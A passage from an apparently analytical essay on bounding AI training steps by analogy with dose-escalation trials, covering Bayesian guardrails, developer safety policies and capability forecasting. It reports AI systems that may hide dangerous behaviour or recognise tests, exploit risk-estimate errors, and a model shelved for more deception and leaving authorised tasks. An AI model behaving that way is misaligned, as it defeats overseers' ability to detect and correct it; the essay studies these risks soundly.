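A developer would also use up the permitted steps quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that training compute had grown about fourfold a year. Combined with algorithmic improvements that double effective compute every nine months, that growth would raise effective compute roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, a 4.6-fold step would last eight months, a 1.5-fold step two months and a 1.2-fold step under a month.

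Suppose the developer takes the 4.6-fold step at α = 0.25 and conclusive tests show the new model is still below the threshold. The next step could be 1.8-fold and the one after that 1.5-fold. In EWOC, a good result from one patient makes high values of the MTD more likely. Here a good result shows only that the threshold lies further on, and each step brings the developer closer to where the forecasters expect it. The risk of crossing the threshold also accumulates over steps, as the risk of an overdose does in a trial.

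### Where the comparison with a trial breaks down

Dose finding and AI training both involve raising a quantity in stages towards an unknown threshold. In both, too small a step has drawbacks, and each stage produces evidence for the next. The comparison covers only the size of a step, not the whole system of drug regulation. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that FDA-style drug approval would fit frontier AI poorly if regulators applied it simplistically.

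A trial treats many patients, and a dose that kills one does not kill the rest. Investigators expect some overdoses and can stop or reduce the dose. AI development is closer to treating a single patient. If an overshoot leads to a permanent loss of control, developers can't apply the lesson to a later attempt, so keeping the average number of overshoots low is not enough protection. This is a strong reason to set α far below the 0.25 usual in cancer trials.

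Investigators also learn from the DLTs they accept in a trial, which lead them to lower the dose when it has gone too high. AI developers cannot locate a catastrophic threshold by crossing it repeatedly. They need milder warning events, and evidence that these become more common as a model nears the threshold. Cancer trials don't need such evidence, because DLTs are the harm that investigators want to limit. If a model could hide its dangerous behaviour, the warning events might be absent even when it was close to the threshold.

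The timing of harm differs as well. Investigators choose a dose, give it, and watch for DLTs over a few weeks. An AI model could cause harm during training, while employees use it inside the company, or after release. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm in the first two periods, so assessors would have to apply the bound before training starts, when they know least about the model, and check it again at intermediate stages.

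*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of running the current one. The danger of training depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed, while the danger of running a model grows with every month of use. At a constant hazard of 1% a month, the probability of catastrophe within a year is about 11%, even if the developer trains nothing new. An overshoot bound limits only the advance in capability, so a developer that complied with it could still accumulate risk by running a model for a long time.

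Safety research could also shift the AI threshold T further ahead by making a given level of capability less dangerous, whereas a drug's MTD does not rise while investigators wait. Gan's model gives an example, using parameters mostly from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The final model's hazard without protection is 57 times the permitted ceiling, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times. This takes at least 17.2 months with all computation devoted to safety research. If a rival's progress allows development to last 30 months at most, safety research must be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity. An overshoot bound with a fixed T would ignore the main benefit of a pause, so forecasters would need to update T whenever safeguards improve or weaken.

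### The case for such a rule

People using the rule would have to state assumptions they usually leave vague. Two people who disagree about whether a company should train a larger model may differ on where the danger lies, how sure anyone can be, or how bad an overshoot would be compared with a delay. The worked example gives each of these a separate number, and changing one at a time shows how much of the dispute it explains. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5, moving from α = 0.25 to α = 0.05 cuts the step from 4.6 times to 1.5 times. Better forecasting can restore most of the difference without changing α.

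Auditors could check compliance if the developer recorded its forecast, its planned compute and its α before training. They could also score the forecasters on less dangerous capabilities. If forecasters give 0.25-quantiles for 20 such capabilities, models should reach about five of them earlier than those quantiles. If they reach many more than five early, the forecasts were too optimistic about safety. *Keep the Future Human* describes one way to enforce the limit, with chips that perform only a licensed amount of training before they need new permission.

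A developer would also gain from reducing uncertainty. With α = 0.01 and the original forecast, a company would not be allowed to proceed, but if it produced evidence that halved the standard deviation, it could take a step of 2.6 times. A fixed compute cap would not reward such evidence. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for its risk cap, which would let a company move faster if it adopted less efficient but safer algorithms.

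### The case against it

An answer such as "1.5 times the present compute" could be falsely precise. It looks like a measurement, but it may come from a few people's guesses about a capability that no model has yet shown. A developer that had already decided on a large step could look for forecasters who would justify it. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure risk assessors. It also warns that a government could abuse this kind of assessment more easily than a limit on compute, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

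The prior may determine the answer, especially when α is small. Suppose a second group of forecasters agrees with the first on the median and the 0.25-quantile of T, but considers large surprises more likely. A Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal curve but has thicker tails, would represent this view. With α = 0.25, both groups permit 4.6 times the present compute. With α = 0.05, the first group permits 1.5 times and the second permits no step, because it gives a 5.4% chance that the threshold has already been passed.

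The two groups disagree mainly about rare events, for which there are few data. A cancer trial has dozens of results that can partly correct a poor prior, but an AI developer might take only five or six large steps. Auditors could not check the tail either, since even well-calibrated forecasters would need hundreds of forecasts to show that their 1% quantiles were right.

These objections are strongest when α is small, and irreversible harm calls for a small α. A regulator might respond by adding a fixed cap on step size, as many drug trials do. If α = 0.01 and the prior honestly reflects uncertainty, the bound may also permit no further step for years. Supporters of a pause might welcome that, but the regulator would then be imposing a pause through a choice of prior, and arguing for the pause directly would be more honest.

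### Bounding the harm from a single action

The machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues have used Bayesian posteriors to bound a related quantity, the probability that an AI system's next action causes harm. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explains that ordinary safety tests are spot checks, and that a system may behave well because it recognises the test. A guardrail would instead assess each action the system proposes and block those with too high a risk.

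Several theories may fit the data but give different risks for the same action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a plausible and cautious theory and use its risk as an upper bound on the true risk. An invented example with three theories shows how this works.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
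|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The posterior-weighted average risk is 4.2%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit on this average would allow the action. But if theory C is true, the action is more likely than not to cause harm.

One result from Bengio and colleagues applies to independent observations from a process that never changes. They multiply each theory's posterior probability by its predicted risk and select the theory with the largest product. In the table, that theory is C, with a product of 0.03, so the guardrail uses C's predicted risk of 60% and blocks the action. After enough observations, the selected theory's risk is always at least as high as the true risk. The result does not specify how many observations this takes.

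The paper's other main result allows the data to change over time, for example because the AI's own actions affect what it observes. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction κ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. (The paper calls this fraction α, but it is unrelated to EWOC's α.) The guardrail then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. With κ = 0.10, it drops theory C and uses 2%. With κ = 0.04, it keeps C and uses 60%.

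If κ is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's risk estimate is at least as high as the true risk for every action at every time. This holds because the chance that the true theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory stays above the cutoff κ, so the highest risk among the remaining theories is at least the true risk.

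The guarantee requires the system to give the true theory a prior probability above zero. Someone must also have specified what counts as harm. The data must record harm correctly, because a theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm make identical predictions until somebody tampers with the records. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises the question of whether anyone can enforce these conditions without assuming the safety that the guarantee is meant to establish. Bengio and colleagues themselves list unsolved practical problems, including computing the posterior, finding the cautious theory quickly, and stopping an AI from exploiting errors in the risk estimate.

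They tested the guardrails in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a set limit causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 equally likely theories, so κ must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, for a 95% guarantee. In 10,000 games for each setting, guardrails with a very low κ caused few explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little. Guardrails with κ near 1 blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Their risk estimates were usually too low for actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Even a guardrail given the true theory did badly when it allowed a 10% risk per action, since 25 such actions carry a 93% chance of an explosion.

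### From an action to a training step

An EWOC-style rule adds up the probability of all theories that put an action's risk above the limit. In the example with a 5% risk limit, only theory C does, and its probability is 0.05, so the rule permits the action at α = 0.25 and forbids it at α = 0.01. The guardrail instead blocks the action if a single sufficiently plausible theory puts its risk above the limit, however low the risk is under the others. This makes the guardrail more cautious about unlikely disasters, but it also blocks many harmless actions.

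A guardrail also judges only one action by an existing system, and refusing that action usually does little harm, whereas a training step creates a new system that may take millions of actions in situations nobody has listed. To bound the risk of the step, forecasters would need to predict what the new model will be able and inclined to do, and how well its safeguards will work. A guardrail could make a trained model less dangerous, and so move the threshold T further ahead, but it could not by itself determine how large the next model may be.

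Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, come closer to a bound on training. They propose a system that predicts the truth of statements and has no goals of its own. Training would never reward it for the effects of its predictions on the world. They call a version of this predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would carry too high a risk of a specified harm, and they prove that

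P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, they group all possible predictors by how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

Those figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues measure neither quantity. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such errors directly. The argument does not cover models trained by reinforcement learning to achieve results in the world, deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data. Within those limits, the argument bounds the probability that a training process yields a dangerous system, which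 the action guardrail does not. But neither C nor R is a function of compute in the theorem, so a regulator could not use it to calculate the largest permissible step.

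## Whether present AI rules and forecasts could support such a bound

An overshoot bound needs a rule that makes permission to train depend on the size of the next training step, and a trustworthy forecast of where the danger begins. By late 2026 neither existed. The main developers' safety policies and the EU's code of practice set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but did not cap the size of a training step or state an acceptable probability of crossing a threshold. Some earlier policies came closer, with tests at fixed multiples of effective compute. Developers later dropped those multiples, in Anthropic's case partly because it could not confidently predict what a somewhat larger model could do.

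### What the current rules limit

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists capability thresholds and the precautions each calls for in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. One threshold is the ability to replace the few experts now needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The policy does not limit how much more compute a model may use than its predecessor. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

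Because the reports come every six months, the growth in capability between them depends on the pace of progress. The policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from more computation and threefold from better algorithms. Doubling that pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year, which Anthropic would treat as crossing a threshold if AI's own contribution to research could plausibly explain it. Effective compute would then grow ninefold between reports instead of threefold, at the time when frequent checks matter most. The 30-day rule helps, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic decides that a model is more dangerous.

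Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has or will imminently have a model able to automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Critical rule is closer to an overshoot bound because it applies before release. But it takes effect when a model reaches the threshold, while an overshoot bound would apply when the next model might reach it. OpenAI was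 rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, it depends on compute thresholds, because the laws do. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a threshold determines which models the law covers and does not limit how far a developer may exceed it.

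Since its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has used early-warning tests with an alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. The framework does not specify how far below the critical level the threshold should be. It also provides for assessing the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training "where appropriate", but sets no limit on that likelihood.

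The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the forecast that the bound needs. Developers who sign it define risk tiers and add a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached, and may give this estimate as a time range or a probability distribution. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May partly to explain how its practices fit the code.

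A developer that supplied a full distribution would provide much of what an overshoot bound requires, although someone would still have to convert dates into effective compute. But the code does not require a full distribution, and a developer can comply with a range such as "between one and three years". The code also does not set an α, so even a precise forecast would not determine the largest permissible step.

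### What became of compute-based tests

All three developers once tied their tests to effective compute. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, called for them at every fourfold increase. In its first framework, of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. The table shows how long each increase would take if effective compute grew tenfold a year, the pace that the estimates in the previous section imply.

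| Developer | Original interval in effective compute | Time at tenfold growth a year | Later approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twofold | 3.6 months | Capability thresholds |
| Anthropic | Fourfold | 7.2 months | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold | 9.3 months | Regular tests with an alert threshold |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month interval for improvements made after the main training run. A developer that tested on time and found no danger could continue, so none of these intervals was a step cap. But a developer can stop a run if a test during training finds danger, so a short interval limits how far the run can overshoot undetected.

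Anthropic paired its testing interval with a sixfold safety buffer. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model still had at most one-sixth of the effective compute a dangerous model would need. If a model passed, the developer could increase effective compute fourfold before the next test and still have a margin of 6/4, or 1.5.

Whether this margin is enough depends on how accurately the developer can predict the distance to the threshold. Suppose the median forecast of that distance is sixfold, with a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. A fourfold step then meets α = 0.25 only if one standard deviation of the forecast is no more than a factor of 1.8. The limit is a factor of 1.3 for α = 0.05 and 1.2 for α = 0.01. If the standard deviation were a factor of 3.2, as in the previous section's worked example, the fourfold step would have a 36% chance of crossing the threshold.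 Anthropic meant the buffer as a margin rather than a median forecast, so its actual risk may have been lower, but justifying a margin also requires a forecast.

Anthropic could not supply such a bound. Anthropic (2026) disclosed on the policy's web page, in a review of its first year under the policy, that the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough estimates because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. It also reported finishing one round of tests three days late.

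In October 2024 Anthropic therefore replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model. It kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the one for later improvements from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. By May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The February 2026 rewrite moved to periodic Risk Reports.

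One change came from rushed testing, which a developer can fix with more staff or better automation. The other came from the lack of a forecast, a more basic obstacle that would also hinder an overshoot bound.

### The checks and pauses of autumn 2026

Some newer commitments apply before or during training, when an overshoot bound would have to work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for the practice. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused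 its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of thresholds before going on. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The level of the first threshold and the way to pass it are still undecided, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

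OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one shared measure of progress alongside other tests. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if eight continuations were equally likely. Perplexity would have an advantage over compute as the "dose" in an overshoot bound, because it would reflect improvements in both algorithms and hardware. But reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and a limit on perplexity alone would miss those gains. Regulators would also need to make every developer measure perplexity on the same text.

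Anthropic has put more emphasis on how fast AI advances. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). As a first step, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving later models. The company is also delaying its next main training run by at least six weeks (Parekh 2026, *AI*), and Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

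Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, so the waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop but only slows from 90 to 50 km/h.

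The comparison shows how a speed limit differs from an overshoot bound. A slower car still reaches the edge if it keeps going. Slowing down helps only if the developer uses the time to locate the edge or improve its safeguards. A waiting period requires neither, and it allows a large step as readily as a small one. An overshoot bound has the opposite weakness, because it allows steps in quick succession as long as each one meets the limit.

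### How well anyone can forecast the next model

Developers can forecast at least one property of a larger model well, its average error in predicting text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of 2023 describes predicting GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Perplexity is calculated directly from this error, so a developer could probably also forecast how much a planned training run would lower perplexity.

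Predicting what the model can do with that improvement is harder. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (December 2024). They trained a series of small models, using 1% of the compute needed for two target models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used the small models to predict the target models' error on each task, then used that error to predict accuracy. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy for both target models. The predictions were worse on tasks where scores fluctuated more during training.

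Such successes may not be typical. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data in their 2025 paper *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. A regulator could not tell in advance whether a new dangerous capability would scale predictably.

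Tests of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) are closer to the capabilities that matter. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, also from 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on the past results of 38 models. They used release dates to predict models' ratings in head-to-head comparisons, and those ratings to predict scores on agent tasks. They predicted that at the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, among the best results at the time, so the forecast was about six points too high.

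That forecast is useful for a year ahead, but it depends on the date and not on the size of the training run, so a regulator could not use it to distinguish a 1.5-fold step from a 4.6-fold one. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted only 54% for general agents when little effort is made to bring out their abilities. The difference would matter a great deal if a dangerous threshold lay between 54% and 87%.

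Other research forecasts the risks of an existing model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses small tests to predict rare harmful answers across up to a thousand times as many queries. The method could improve an estimate of the harm from releasing a model, but it does not predict how a larger model would behave.

Expert judgement is an alternative to fitted curves, but its record on AI is mixed at best. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 2.3%, and AI experts at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. If this had been a dangerous capability with α = 0.05, the step would have been allowed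 under the superforecasters' estimate but not the experts'. One surprise does not prove that a forecast was poor, since events with a 2.3% probability do happen, but both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests. Errors in the same direction are more worrying for a safety bound than random ones.

Progress in 2026 has been at least as hard to anticipate. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small game-like environments where the player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

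If effective compute grew tenfold a year, those eight months would amount to a single step of the size that α = 0.25 permitted in the previous section's worked example. Anthropic's old fourfold testing interval might have required only one test between almost complete failure and a high score. Actual growth may have been faster, and ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability. Still, a low score in March was no evidence that a high one was far away.

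The result also depended on how the testers ran the model. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. A forecast of the threshold would therefore have to account for both a model's training and the tools that users might build around it.

### Dangers that developers found after training

A developer can learn late that its model has reached a risk threshold, as happened with OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that preliminary tests of its upcoming model Astra could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

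The model had this capability before OpenAI was sure of it. Whether that counts as an overshoot depends on the safeguards, which OpenAI then strengthened. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, a rough indication of what it takes to raise the threshold.

A later case casts doubt on whether a single threshold exists. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The tests kept the model from being released to the public, but they took place after training, when it was too late to bound overshoot.

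OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the later model is both more capable and better behaved, risk depends on how the developer trains each model as well as on effective compute. The parallel with EWOC then fails, because EWOC relies on toxicity rising with dose. An overshoot bound may therefore suit dangerous abilities, which tend to grow with scale, better than bad behaviour, which may appear in one model and not in the next.

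Tests can also miss a danger. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

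This matters more for the next model than for the current one. If the risk is low because the model's capability is limited, a training step removes some of that protection. Passing the tests is also weak evidence of low risk if a riskier model would probably pass them too, just as a report of few DLTs is weak evidence of safety when it comes from a clinic that often misses them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and behaviour will change suddenly with scale.

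### Judgement or numerical limits

Anthropic gives several reasons for relying on arguments and judgement. Tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or give a warning far below the real threshold, and the best tests change often. A fixed list of precautions for future models proved too rigid. Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections went ahead, the world could be less safe, so the company no longer commits to keeping its own models' absolute risk at an acceptable level regardless of what rivals do.

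OpenAI says rigorous safety cases are difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This is a serious objection to numerical limits. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by testing many valves, but each frontier model differs from earlier ones in ways that may matter.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, narrowly favours being honest about constraints over retaining commitments that a company will not follow in practice. But GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

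The competition argument explains why a company might not bind itself alone, but it does not count against a numerical limit that binds every developer. Both companies now favour common rules. Anthropic planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI supports compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

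One argument for quantified limits is that verbal estimates are vague. Anthropic's August report concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If the first phrase covers probabilities from 1% to 10% and the second from 55% to 75%, the chance that such misalignment exists and its harm goes unmitigated is between 0.25% and 4.5%. Under a limit of 1%, some readers would find this risk acceptable and others would not, though both could agree with the report's wording.

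Outsiders could also score a developer's forecasts if the forecasts included numbers. If a developer only calls a capability unlikely in the next model and the capability then appears, nobody can say how wrong the forecast was. The AI Futures Project's cap on takeover risk would require such numbers.

These arguments support publishing probabilities more strongly than making a permit depend on them. Publishing even a poor forecast is useful because people can compare it with what happens and improve the next one, whereas a permit needs a forecast that is already good. At α = 0.25 the existing methods might be adequate for some well-studied abilities, but at α = 0.01 nobody has shown that a forecast of a dangerous capability is reliable. The bound could then stall development, as the 25% rule can stall a trial, and developers may learn little about a larger model by repeating a training run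 at the same scale.
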